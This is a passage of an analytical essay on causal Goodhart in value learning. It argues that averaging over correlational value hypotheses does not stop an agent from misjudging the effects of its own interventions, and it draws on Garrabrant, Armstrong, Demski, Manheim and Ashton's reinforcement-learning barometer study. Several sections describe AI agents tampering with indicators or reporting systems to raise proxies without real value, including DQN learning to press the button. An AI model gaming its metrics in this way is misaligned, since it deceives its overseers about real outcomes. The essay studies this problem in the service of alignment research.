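# Why Averaging over Correlational Value Hypotheses Fails When an Agent Intervenes

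## Background: learning what is valuable from observable features

Value learning is the problem of how an agent can find out what it should bring about when it can observe only outward signs of that thing. Schools face a version of this problem. They exist so that pupils learn, but nobody can see learning, so teachers and officials go by test scores. Scores are good evidence as long as they come about in the usual way, since pupils who know more answer more questions correctly. But a teacher can also raise the scores by replacing wrong answers with right ones, without the pupils learning anything.

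Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe helping the Chicago public schools choose classrooms to retake a standardized test under much tighter security, three to four weeks after the first sitting. Of the 117 classrooms retested, 51 had shown both unusually large gains and suspicious answer sheets (for example, many pupils gave the same run of answers, or pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right). Other classrooms had also made large gains, but their answer sheets looked ordinary. Anyone going by the original scores alone would have counted both groups as successes. On the retest, reading scores in the suspicious classrooms fell by 16.2 points, slightly more than the 15 or so points a typical pupil gains in a year, while reading scores in the other high-gain classrooms rose slightly. The contrast in maths was weaker, with scores falling by more than 10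 points in the suspicious classrooms and by 3.3 in the other high-gain classrooms.

### Value hypotheses and the agent that averages them

Value (V) is the outcome that the agent should bring about, and the agent usually does not observe it. In the school case, value is learning. An indicator (X) is an observable feature that the agent uses as evidence of value, such as a test score. A value hypothesis is a candidate account of how value depends on or correlates with observable features. For example, one hypothesis might be that learning rises steadily with the reading score, while another might give the reading score little weight and homework a lot.

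An agent rarely knows which of its hypotheses is right. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a way to act anyway, which the LessWrong wiki's entry on *value learning* quotes. The designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions (a utility function assigns a number to each way things might go) in place of a single one, with a probability for each that depends on the agent's history so far. The agent then works out an expected value over the whole pool. An agent that does this with value hypotheses is a posterior-mean agent, "posterior" being the statistician's word for a probability that takes the data into account. Its rule is to choose the action

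$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i P(h_i \mid D)\, V_i(a)$$

where $D$ is the data, $P(h_i \mid D)$ is the probability of hypothesis $h_i$ given the data, and $V_i(a)$ is the value to expect from action $a$ if $h_i$ is true. Suppose the agent gives one hypothesis probability 0.7 and another 0.3. An action worth 10 on the likelier hypothesis and −5 on the other averages 5.5. An action worth 6 on both averages 6, so the agent takes that one. This is the attraction of averaging: the agent gives up a little on its favourite hypothesis to avoid a loss on a rival.

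The formula does not specify how the agent derives $V_i(a)$ from a hypothesis. A correlational value hypothesis contains only $E[V \mid X = x]$, the average value among cases in which the agent observes the indicator at $x$. A causal value hypothesis also contains $E[V \mid do(X = x)]$, the average value that would result if the agent set the indicator to $x$. An agent with only correlational hypotheses can use only the observed average, even when deciding whether to change the indicator.

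### Seeing and doing

A causal graph makes the difference between these two quantities exact. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. A common cause influences both the indicator and value, so they correlate even if neither affects the other. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, cheap treatment will correlate with good outcomes, because the patients' earlier health influences both the treatment and the outcome.

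Ashton (2020) describes a toy problem with a common cause in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*. A dog in Scotland wants to know whether its walk will be sunny. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, is high or low with equal probability, and it affects both the weather on the walk and the reading of a barometer in the house. The reading matches the pressure nine times in ten. High pressure brings sun nine times in ten, and low pressure brings rain nine times in ten. The barometer also has a button that makes the reading high whatever the pressure.

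Sun has value 1 and rain has value 0. (In Ashton's full version, the dog also decides whether to wear a coat, and its reward depends on both the coat and the weather.) If the dog sees a high reading and has not touched the button, the pressure is high with probability 0.9, and the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the dog has pressed the button, the same high reading gives no information about the pressure, which is still high with probability 0.5. The chance of sun is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as with no barometer.

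Pressing the button is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. The notation $do(X = x)$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the graph, an intervention on X deletes every arrow that points into X and leaves the other arrows alone. When a common cause C is the only link between X and V, the two averages are

$$E[V \mid X = x] = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, E[V \mid c]$$

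$$E[V \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_c P(c)\, E[V \mid c]$$

Observing $x$ provides evidence about C, so one's beliefs about C should change from $P(c)$ to $P(c \mid x)$. Setting $x$ provides no such evidence, so $P(c)$ stays the same, and so does the expected value, whichever $x$ one chooses.

An indicator can also correlate with value because value causes it. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a pressure gauge on an espresso machine's boiler. The pressure causes the reading, so the reading is good evidence of the pressure, but forcing the gauge to zero doesn't change the pressure. Test scores are also largely effects of what they measure.

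Observing an indicator and setting it can support different conclusions about value, even when the indicator does influence value. The same survey gives the example of a farmer whose lawn sprinkler makes the pavement slippery. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler has been on for a long time learns something about the season, and so about how much rain to expect, and rain also makes the pavement slippery. If the farmer turns the sprinkler on, the fact that it is running is not evidence about the season, so the observed correlation between the sprinkler and slipperiness gives the wrong size for the sprinkler's effect.

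### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Writers on policy and on AI usually discuss such failures under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that at least four separate mechanisms go by this name. He writes of a "goal" and a "proxy" for it, roughly value and indicator, and illustrates most of them with basketball:

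- Regressional Goodhart: picking cases with a high proxy also picks cases in which the proxy happens to overshoot the goal, so a random seven-footer will probably play less well than his height suggests.
- Causal Goodhart: the proxy and the goal correlate, but the proxy does not cause the goal, so intervening on the proxy may leave the goal where it was.
- Extremal Goodhart: very high proxy values can occur in circumstances quite unlike the ordinary ones behind the correlation, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
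- Adversarial Goodhart: once somebody optimizes for a proxy, others with different aims have a reason to make the proxy serve those aims, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

His model of causal Goodhart covers both structures above, the one where the goal causes the proxy and the one where a third variable causes both. In each case the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal and its causes does not raise the goal. His example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball. In the notation above, this person expects $E[V \mid X = x]$ but gets the lower $E[V \mid do(X = x)]$, and causal Goodhart is the difference.

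Garrabrant also gives a test that separates causal Goodhart from the other three. Causal Goodhart goes away if one only selects among existing cases with a high proxy and does not intervene to raise it. Someone who needs a tall person to reach a shelf can ask at the basketball club, but practising basketball would not make them taller. The dog can wait indoors until the barometer reads high by itself. The other failures remain under selection, because the highest scorers still include lucky cases, freak cases, and players who lied about their height.

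The test also shows when purely correlational knowledge is enough to avoid this failure. Garrabrant's example is choosing between finished algorithms by their performance on sample inputs, where the choice doesn't affect how well any of them works. Correlational knowledge also handles part of regressional Goodhart, because an agent that knows the true $E[V \mid X = x]$ has already allowed for the overshoot in its estimate. But correlational knowledge doesn't account for the effects of an intervention. When an agent does change the proxy, Garrabrant recommends first inferring the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal.

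He did not think the problem was urgent. He wrote that people mostly avoid the naive version and that he could not think of a good AI example. Three years later, Ashton supplied a small one by training two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (programs that learn from reward by trial and error) on the dog's problem. When the pressure was hidden, DQN, which learns from a stored memory of past experience, learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and go out without a coat once it was high. A2C, which learns only from experience with its current strategy, learned to wait for a high reading. Each algorithm did this in all ten of its training runs. DQN earned an average reward of 2.05, and A2C earned 4.15. When Ashton included the pressure in DQN's input, it found the best strategy every time.

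Ashton guesses that this happens because DQN's memory does not keep the previous action, so good walks after accurate readings get mixed up with disappointing ones after a press. He did not test this separately. The problem is a toy one, the algorithms ran on default settings, and neither algorithm is a posterior-mean agent. Still, DQN had 100,000 practice episodes in which it could press the button and find out what followed, and that was not enough. This counts against the view that such errors are easy to avoid.

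### The narrow sense and the wide one

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) revised the taxonomy and widened the term "causal Goodhart" to cover any collapse of the relation between metric and goal that is caused by an action of the "regulator", meaning whoever uses the metric to pursue the goal. They sort the cases by where in the causal graph the regulator intervenes. For example, a regulator may use a model of wind speeds to site windmills, but enough windmills in one area change the wind there, and the old relationship no longer holds. They point out that this can happen without anyone being uncertain or mistaken about anything, though mistakes about causes and lack of foresight can also lead to it.

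Altered grades are another of their examples. A teacher can change grades without believing that this helps anyone learn, but the grades then stop measuring learning. In a footnote, they restrict the example to a teacher who is the regulator. If the teacher is someone else's agent and has separate aims, they treat the case as adversarial Goodhart. On that reading, the Chicago classrooms are mostly an adversarial case, because the school system used the scores for purposes that included deciding which schools to put on probation, and the cheating was a response to that.

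A builder who foresees the change in the wind and allows for it has made no error, but the relation has still collapsed, so the case counts as causal Goodhart only under the wide definition. In the narrow sense of 2017, somebody acts on an indicator expecting value to move as the observed correlation suggested, and it does not. A posterior-mean agent would go wrong in this way, by misjudging what its own actions will do, so from here on "causal Goodhart" without qualification means the narrow sense.

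Later papers use the term "causal Goodhart" in different ways. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits the joint paper with the taxonomy but defines the causal kind narrowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls causal Goodhart a generalization of the regressional kind and describes it as a failure of selection. In its example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. This example fails Garrabrant's test because, if length and quality share a cause in the pool of existing answers, the longer answers will be better on average. Selecting them is useless only if the correlation is missing from that pool, or if something other than informativeness made those answers long.

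*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, gives the shortest example of causal Goodhart, which is trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. The only protection they see is to get counterfactuals right, meaning that the agent correctly works out what would happen if it acted in one way or another. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should do this. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski considered whether an agent can protect itself from Goodhart failures by spreading its belief over many possible utility functions, and doubted that this is enough. But he left out causal Goodhart because it opens up "the whole decision-theoretic can of worms".

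Suppose the posterior-mean agent holds only correlational hypotheses and can change the indicators itself. Does averaging over the hypotheses protect it from causal Goodhart? If not, what would the hypotheses have to contain, and could the agent learn it?

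## Why averaging correlational hypotheses fails when the agent intervenes

Averaging does not protect such an agent. The argument has four premises:

1. Each hypothesis gives only $E[V \mid X = x]$, the value to expect when the agent observes the indicator at $x$.
2. New data change only the weights on the hypotheses. They do not change what any hypothesis predicts, and they do not add hypotheses.
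3. The agent sets the indicator by a route that is absent from its data.
4. When the agent uses that route, $E[V \mid do(X = x)]$ differs from $E[V \mid X = x]$.

Under the first two premises, when the agent considers setting the indicator to $x$, its only estimate is a weighted average of the values that go with an observed $x$. The last two premises make this the wrong estimate for the action. The average might still equal the correct value by chance. But more data of the same kind shift the weights towards the hypotheses that best predict what the agent observes, so the average settles near $E[V \mid X = x]$ and no longer matches the correct value.

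Could the averaging itself add something that no single hypothesis contains? It can't, because an average of conditional expectations is another conditional expectation. Write $m_i(x)$ for the value that hypothesis $h_i$ predicts when the agent observes $x$, and $w_i$ for its weight $P(h_i \mid D)$. Now imagine building a population case by case. For each case, draw a hypothesis with probability $w_i$, draw a reading of the indicator from the usual spread of readings, and draw a value whose mean is $m_i(x)$. In this population,

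$$E[V \mid X = x] = \sum_i P(h_i \mid x, D)\, m_i(x) = \sum_i w_i\, m_i(x)$$

The first step uses the law of total expectation, which says that an overall average is the weighted average of the group averages. The second step holds because none of the hypotheses specifies how common each reading is, so a reading on its own is not evidence for one over another. If they did, the weights would vary with $x$, but every term would still be an observed average. The right-hand side is the posterior-mean agent's estimate, and the left-hand side is an observed average in a population where nobody intervenes, so the agent's estimate is just another correlational hypothesis.

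Averaging reduces error when the hypotheses err in different directions. Here they all err in the same direction, because they describe only what correlates with an observed reading and not what happens when the agent sets the reading itself. Averaging them therefore leaves the shared error in place.

An agent could also condition on its own action, which would give it more information than $x$ alone. The first premise rules this out by assumption.

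### A worked example

The barometer problem has the right structure for an example, but a continuous scale makes the size of the error easier to see. Let $Z$ be a hidden common cause with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The indicator and value each equal $Z$ plus some noise of their own:

$$X = Z + \varepsilon_X \qquad V = Z + \varepsilon_V$$

The two noises are independent of each other and of $Z$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of $X$ and $V$ is then 1 and the variance of $X$ is 2, so the slope of $V$ on $X$ is 1/2, and $E[V \mid X = x] = 0.5x$. If the agent sets $X$ itself, the first equation no longer holds but the second still does, so $V$ averages 0 whatever $x$ the agent chooses.

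Suppose the agent holds three equally likely hypotheses, under which value rises by 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 per unit of the indicator $X$. Setting $X$ to $x$ subtracts $x^2/20$ from the agent's payoff. The average slope is 0.5, so the agent maximizes $0.5x - x^2/20$ and picks $x = 5$. It expects a value of 2.5 and a subtraction of 1.25, for a net gain of 1.25. It actually gets a value of 0 on average, so it loses 1.25, whereas it would have lost nothing by leaving the indicator alone.

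At $x = 5$ the three hypotheses predict net gains of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. All of them favour the action, so there is no disagreement for the agent to hedge against. A more cautious agent might judge each action by the least favourable hypothesis. It would use the slope 0.4, set $X$ to 4, expect to gain 0.8 and lose 0.8. In general, an agent that uses the slope $s$ sets $X$ to $10s$, expects to gain $5s^2$ and loses $5s^2$:

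| Slope the agent uses | Sets X to | Expects | Gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (least favourable hypothesis) | 4 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 (average of the three) | 5 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.6 (most favourable hypothesis) | 6 | +1.80 | −1.80 |
| 0.375 (average after adding a hypothesis with slope 0) | 3.75 | +0.70 | −0.70 |

More passive observations do not help. After ten thousand more, the agent would be almost certain that the slope is 0.5, which is the true slope among cases that nobody has interfered with. But it would still set $X$ to 5 again and lose another 1.25.

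The last row of the table shows that learning from passive observations can make the agent do worse. Suppose we add a fourth hypothesis, on which value does not vary with the indicator, and give all four equal weight. This hypothesis is false as a description of the data, but it gives the right answer about setting $X$, so adding it cuts the agent's loss to 0.70. About a hundred passive observations are then usually enough to drive its weight close to zero, and the loss climbs back towards 1.25.

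### When the average is safe

If any of the four premises is false, the failure no longer follows. The simplest fix is to give the agent hypotheses that include $E[V \mid do(X = x)]$, so that it can average those expectations when it plans an action. In the example, an agent sure that setting $X$ has no effect on value would leave $X$ alone. Such hypotheses can also be wrong about effects.

An agent might be able to rewrite its hypotheses as well as reweight them. Suppose it learns what value resulted each time it set $X$ to 5. If it can form new hypotheses, it might notice that the disappointing cases are the ones it produced itself, and start to treat them separately. The agent in the example can only reweight, so it treats each disappointment as another case with $X$ at 5 and a low value. If it starts from equal weights, its belief moves to the lowest slope it has, 0.4, and stays there.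 It then sets $X$ to 4 every time and loses 0.8 every time. Ashton's guess about why DQN kept pressing the barometer's button is similar.

The premise about the route fails if the agent only selects cases where the indicator is already high, for the reason Garrabrant gave. It also fails if the data come from cases where somebody set $X$ in the way the agent plans to and chose the setting independently of anything that affects value, for instance by tossing a coin. The observed average in such data equals the average under intervention, which is why people run randomized trials.

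Some ways of changing an indicator do carry value along. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can step in:

- In a shared cause intervention, the regulator changes something that affects both the metric and the goal.
- In an intermediary intervention, the regulator changes something on the causal path from the goal to the metric. Correcting a pupil's answers before anyone marks them would be a case, since the answers lie between learning and the score.
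- In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly.

The worked example is a case of metric manipulation, and an intermediary intervention would have been just as useless, because the goal lies upstream of the change. If the agent could raise $Z$ instead, each unit of $Z$ would raise both $X$ and $V$ by one unit, whereas the agent's hypotheses lead it to expect only half a unit of value for each unit of the indicator. The average would still be wrong, but now it would be too low. Manheim and Garrabrant point out a drawback of intervening on the shared cause: if a regulator fixes it at one level everywhere, the only variation left in the metric and the goal is noise, and the metric stops being informative. They illustrate a milder version with two correlated tests. When a teacher trains general test-taking skills, the pupils come to differ less in one of the things that made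 them do well on both tests. The correlation between the scores is then likely to drop, which makes one score a worse predictor of the other even if the pupils are no worse off.

The observed average is also right about interventions when the indicator causes value and nothing else connects the two. For example, we can draw the same conclusion about a light whether we see that its switch is on or turn it on ourselves. But a correlation alone can't show whether the indicator and value are related in this way. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, raises this problem for the metrics developers use to train and evaluate AI systems. It argues that analysts often check whether a metric correlates with what they care about, but that this doesn't show whether improving the metric further will keep improving that thing.

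A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the decision. If changing $X$ by any amount had carried an extra penalty of 2, the agent would have left $X$ alone, because it would have expected a net loss of 0.75.

### Overestimation from noise

Regressional Goodhart is the tendency of the best-looking options to turn out worse than they looked. It doesn't cause the loss in the worked example, because an agent can correct for it and still lose.

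A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, describes the correction in its *AISC team report* (2023). The agent replaces each action's proxy score with the true utility it should expect given that score, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If the agent's beliefs about the errors in the scores are correct, this expectation is right on average even for the chosen action.

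The correction can be large. In one of the team's simulations, errors varied much more for some actions than for others. Expected true utility rose with the proxy score up to a point, but fell back towards the average of all actions at very high scores, plausibly because very high scores in such a population mostly come from actions with large errors.

In the worked example, an agent that took the indicator at face value would expect a value of 5 from a case with $X$ at 5. The slope of 0.5 halves this to 2.5, which corrects exactly for noise. About one untouched case in five thousand has an indicator of 5 or more, and an agent that searched a large population for cases at 5 would find that their value averages 2.5, as expected. But when the agent sets $X$ to 5 itself, it still overestimates the value by 2.5, even though it has fully allowed for noise.

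According to Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an agent must be calibrated to avoid predictable disappointment caused by noisy estimates. This means that nobody should be able to improve its estimates with a rule such as "whenever it expects more than 0.99, mark it down". If estimates above 0.99 keep turning out to be worth 0.5, a calibrated learner corrects them, and may then favour options it rates at 0.989. Bayesian updating alone does not guarantee calibration, because the usual proofs assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Calibration also takes experience, so it offers little protection at extreme values the agent has rarely encountered.

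The agent in the worked example would pass this test on every untouched case. Its estimates are too high only for cases in which it set the indicator, and a calibration check can catch the error only if somebody records the resulting value in those cases and keeps them separate from the rest. If value is usually unobservable, as in the school case, those records may not exist.

The team at AI Safety Camp found that the Bayesian correction has a limit even when the errors are noise. In practice, an agent has to estimate the ideal beliefs about the errors. When it maximizes expected utility under the estimated beliefs, it is again maximizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law now applies to the beliefs. The team considered adding beliefs about how wrong those beliefs are, but concluded that this would only move the problem up another level. They still hoped that the Bayesian agent would be less far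 off than one that trusts the raw scores.

### Demski's doubt and Armstrong's defence

Demski gives a broader reason to distrust averages in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. If a roughly correct utility function becomes dangerous under heavy optimization, he asks why a mixture of such functions would be any safer, since the mixture is also only roughly correct. The mixture may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization before it fails, but he regards that as a difference of degree. He calls this a loose intuition, but it holds exactly for correlational hypotheses, because a mixture of observed averages is itself an observed average.

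Demski also thinks that averaging gives an agent only a weak reason to hedge. If an action is worth 2 under nine of ten equally likely hypotheses and −10 under the tenth, its average value is 0.8, so the agent takes it even though the result is bad if the tenth hypothesis is true. He argues that, in the worst case, the true utility function needs more than half the weight to guarantee that the agent gives it any consideration. He expects better results in practice because plausible hypotheses have to fit the same evidence and so will agree about a lot.

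That agreement is less reassuring when the agent intervenes. The three hypotheses in the worked example agree closely because they fit the same passive data, which is also why all three are wrong about the action. The example doesn't depend on Demski's main technical worry, that none of the agent's hypotheses may be true, because one of the three is exactly true of everything the agent has observed.

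Demski was replying to Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that maximizing expected utility works well if the agent takes all of its uncertainty into account. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong imagines 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. The agent knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising variables, with diminishing returns on each.

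If the agent's utility function contains only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, which raises each to about 14, and ignores everything else. This is the classic Goodhart result. Armstrong then changes the goal to the mean of all 105 variables that people care about. The agent can calculate only the expected value of this mean. It now also spends on the uncertain variables, but less than on the known ones, because each uncertain variable has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering. If some variables are "stiff", meaning that raising them takes 40 times as much spending, it leaves those close to zero.

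Armstrong found this unsatisfactory, because people may lose a great deal if even one thing they care about is missing. So he changed the goal again, to the lowest value among the 105. With few stiff variables, the agent acts as if none of them matters. Once there are about 40, at least one of them almost certainly matters, and the agent has to raise all 1,005. Armstrong writes that this behaviour "does not feel Goodharty at all".

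A commenter objected that the method does not deal with changes of regime, in which optimization itself alters how the variables relate, or with causal errors, in which an action has perverse effects on variables already known to matter. Armstrong answered only the first point. He wrote that the agent will behave more conservatively if the designer expects such a change and includes it in the utility function.

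I think the objection about causes is right about the model's limits, because Armstrong's agent knows what its spending does. Investing in a variable raises it, and the variable is itself one of the things people may care about. The agent is unsure which variables matter, but it never has to ask whether raising a variable by its own action will also produce the value that usually accompanies it. The model therefore supports averaging over hypotheses about what is valuable when the agent already knows the effects of its actions, but the failure in the worked example arises only if the agent doesn't know them.

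Armstrong returned to the subject in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), with a model in which variables can matter in different ways. Suppose that $N$ variables might be good in proportion to their size and that $n$ of them really are. If the agent can't tell which, the averaged utility includes each with weight $n/N$. Other variables might be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and letting one of those fall below zero costs the agent the fraction $n/N$ of the utility from the good ones. A third group might be disastrous when negative. A variable $v$ in that group adds $-(n/N)e^{-v}$, a penalty that grows exponentially as $v$ falls. (Each group has its own $n$ and $N$.)

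A designer who gets $n$ wrong only rescales part of the utility, which Armstrong thinks usually matters little. But leaving a variable out can be ruinous. For example, if an AI's target includes only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make it care about happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong group can do similar damage. Armstrong therefore defends averaging with the proviso that the Goodhart problem remains whenever a key variable is missing.

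In the worked example, the hidden common cause is a missing variable in this sense. If the agent could observe $Z$, the expected value given both $X$ and $Z$ would be $Z$, regardless of $X$. Under a purely correlational hypothesis that included $Z$, setting $X$ would then have no expected benefit. Something like this happened when Ashton added the air pressure to DQN's observations. But this remedy depends on finding the right variable and being able to observe it. If value causes the indicator, as pressure causes the reading on a gauge, there may be no third variable to find, and the agent would have to observe value itself.

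Armstrong also compares averaging with a more conservative rule, which maximizes the lowest utility that any hypothesis assigns. He prefers averaging because it can account for how likely each danger is. If one variable among a trillion trillion is necessary, the conservative rule treats them all as necessary and may give up almost anything to keep them all above zero. He argues, without claiming a full proof, that any good reason for using a conservative rule can be turned into information and added to the average. This fits the worked example, where the conservative agent still lost 0.8 and the good reason for leaving $X$ alone is that setting it has no effect on value. But adding that reason to the average requires a hypothesis about what setting $X$ does, and a pool of correlational hypotheses cannot contain one.

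Manheim took a similar view of caution in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018). He thought it would help considerably with regressional and extremal failures, since designers can limit how hard a system optimizes or check the results before it moves far from familiar conditions. He expected caution to help less with causal mistakes. A system designed to keep its impact small has to estimate that impact with the same mistaken causal model it used to choose the action. People who approve or reject its plans based on projected outcomes may also miss the mistake. He also expected such mistakes to appear mainly after deployment, because developers usually test systems in simple settings whose causal structure they already understand.

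### Does it help if one hypothesis tracks a real cause?

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Manheim nevertheless defended mixtures as a protection against causal Goodhart, at least where no adversary is involved. He wrote that a mixed metric can greatly reduce the damage if a substantial part of it is causally tied to the goal and nobody can game that part.

Manheim's example is an AI whose designers mistakenly believe that endorphins are all that people want. It might fill the universe with drugged rats. The designers could instead give endorphins half the weight and give the other half to something closer to what people mean by a satisfying life. Satisfied people have endorphins too, so satisfying lives would score higher overall if they produced anywhere near as many endorphins as the rats. Manheim conceded that this mistake is so bad that half a universe of rats is still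 a likely outcome.

The reasoning comes from policy. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim looked for ways to stop people from gaming the measures that determine their rewards. A good mix of metrics can make cheating more work than doing the real job. He noted that this argument does not fully apply to AI.

A small model shows when averaging fails. Let $C$ be a true cause of value. Raising $C$ by one unit takes $c$ units of resources and raises value and each of $n$ indicators by one unit. The agent can also falsify any single indicator, which takes $k$ units of resources per unit of increase and doesn't change value. For each indicator, the agent has a hypothesis that value rises one for one with that indicator, and it weights these hypotheses equally. It therefore tries to raise the average of the $n$ indicators using as few resources as it can.

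Working on $C$ raises that average by one unit at cost $c$. Falsifying one indicator by one unit costs $k$ but raises the average by only $1/n$, so raising the average by a full unit this way costs $nk$. The agent works on $C$ only if $c$ is less than $nk$. With $c = 0.8$ and $k = 0.1$, an agent with five indicators falsifies them, because that costs 0.5 per unit. With ten indicators, falsifying costs 1.0 per unit, so the agent works on $C$. Manheim is right that a mixture can help. The agent has no more information about causes than before, but it now produces real value because that is the least costly way to raise its indicators.

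In the earlier example with three slopes, all three hypotheses concern the same indicator, so $n$ is 1 no matter how many such hypotheses the agent holds. Averaging over them does not make the indicator any harder to falsify.

The protection also depends on the weights staying even. Suppose more data single out one of the ten indicators as the best predictor and its weight rises to a half. Falsifying that one indicator now raises the average by half a unit for 0.1, or a full unit for 0.2, so the agent gives up on $C$. Passive data can remove the protection for the same reason they removed the helpful slope of 0 in the earlier example.

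Averaging fails sooner if one easy action raises all the indicators together. Suppose that every indicator reaches the agent through the same reporting system, and that with an effort of 0.3 the agent can alter the system so that each indicator reads one unit higher. The agent will then never work on $C$, which takes an effort of 0.8, however many indicators it has. A teacher who fills in every pupil's answer sheets can similarly raise reading and maths scores together. Protection depends on how many channels someone would have to corrupt separately. If twelve equally weighted indicators came through three separate systems, four through each, and each system took an effort of 0.3 to alter, faking a one-unit rise in the average would take 0.9, and the agent would go back to working on $C$.

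Demski replied to Manheim with a different case. Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance to paperclips being the goal and a 50% chance to staples. This uncertainty doesn't push the agent to satisfy both. It could look for an object that counts as both a paperclip and a staple, but such a hybrid might need more material than either. Suppose the available material makes 100 paperclips, 100 staples or 40 hybrids. The hybrids score 40 on both hypotheses, so they average 40, while making only paperclips averages 50. The agent therefore makes only paperclips, in practice ignoring the chance that staples were the goal.

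Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, discusses a related case in which an agent must choose among the arms of a slot machine without knowing which one pays, and never sees the payout. The agent then maximizes expected value by choosing the arm most likely to pay. On this point Armstrong's analysis supports Demski, although Armstrong still defends using averages in general.

The agent would choose the hybrids if there were enough material to make 60 of them, since they would then average 60. It pursues a joint solution when that solution takes few enough resources, and uncertainty doesn't reduce the resources required. Manheim accepted most of this. He thought that he and Demski differed over whether further assumptions were needed when the uncertainty concerns causes. He argued that an agent that finds the correct causal structure will usually raise all the metrics together,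 whereas interfering with one metric will not raise the others. He suggested testing this on causal graphs in which a system controls a random subset of the variables, and said he was unsure how to do it.

The model with $n$ indicators makes three further assumptions explicit: a lever on the true cause exists, this lever moves every indicator, and no combination of falsifications costs less. An agent with only correlational hypotheses cannot check whether such a lever exists, because the hypotheses treat a unit of an indicator the same whether it came from $C$ or from tampering.

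## Whether conditioning on the agent's own action solves the problem

One could object that a competent Bayesian would not make the mistake in the worked example. An agent that sets the indicator to 5 knows that it did so, and Bayesian reasoning requires it to use everything it knows, so it should use $E[V \mid X = 5, \text{I set } X]$ instead of $E[V \mid X = 5]$. The argument so far has avoided this objection only by assuming that the hypotheses give no value for the expectation that conditions on the agent's action.

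The reply works for Ashton's dog only if its model specifies what the button does. The dog can then condition on a high reading together with a press, which gives the correct chance of sun as long as the dog pressed the button without looking at the barometer first.

The hypotheses in the worked example contain a slope for untouched cases and nothing else. To condition on its own action, the agent has to extend them, and passive data can't tell it how. Suppose the data have already singled out the slope of 0.5. Here are two ways to extend that hypothesis:

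- Value averages $0.5x$ whoever set the indicator.
- Value averages $0.5x$ in untouched cases and 0 in cases where the agent set the indicator.

Both versions give the passive data the same probability, because those data contain no case in which the agent set $X$. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the versions' relative weights as they were in the agent's prior. If the prior weights them equally, the agent uses a slope of 0.25 for its own interventions. It sets $X$ to 2.5 and expects to gain 0.31, but loses 0.31 on average, and it does the same after a million more passive observations. Passive data can rule out the earlier hypothesis with a slope of 0, but not the second version, which correctly describes cases where the agent doesn't intervene.

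So conditioning on the action helps only if the hypotheses already include predictions about value when the agent itself produces $x$. An agent could still try to do without a notion of cause by treating "I set X" as one more feature correlated with value. Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether an agent can choose well this way.

### Good news and good effects

The argument began with a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal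 Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) calculates that if the predictor is right nine times in ten, the agent's expected payoff is 900,000 dollars conditional on taking one box and 101,000 dollars conditional on taking both. Yet the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and whatever they are, the agent gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Richard Jeffrey developed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and its rule is to average the payoffs of an act $a$ using the probability of each state $s$ conditional on the act:

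$$\text{evidential value of } a = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(a, s)$$

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because it evaluates an act only by what it causes. According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, evidential decision theory recommends that people give themselves good news about the world, while causal decision theory recommends that they improve the world they are in.

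In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed an early version of the causal theory from a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to David Lewis. In their view, a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. Gibbard and Harper therefore replaced the conditional probability $P(s \mid a)$ with the probability that $s$ would obtain if the agent did $a$. This probability is the same for both choices because the predictor has already acted.

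The smoking lesion is a more ordinary case with the same structure. In the version in *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, smoking does not cause cancer, contrary to fact. Instead, a genetic lesion tends to cause both, and among people who are alike in having or lacking the lesion, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

| | Share of people | Chance of smoking | Chance of cancer |
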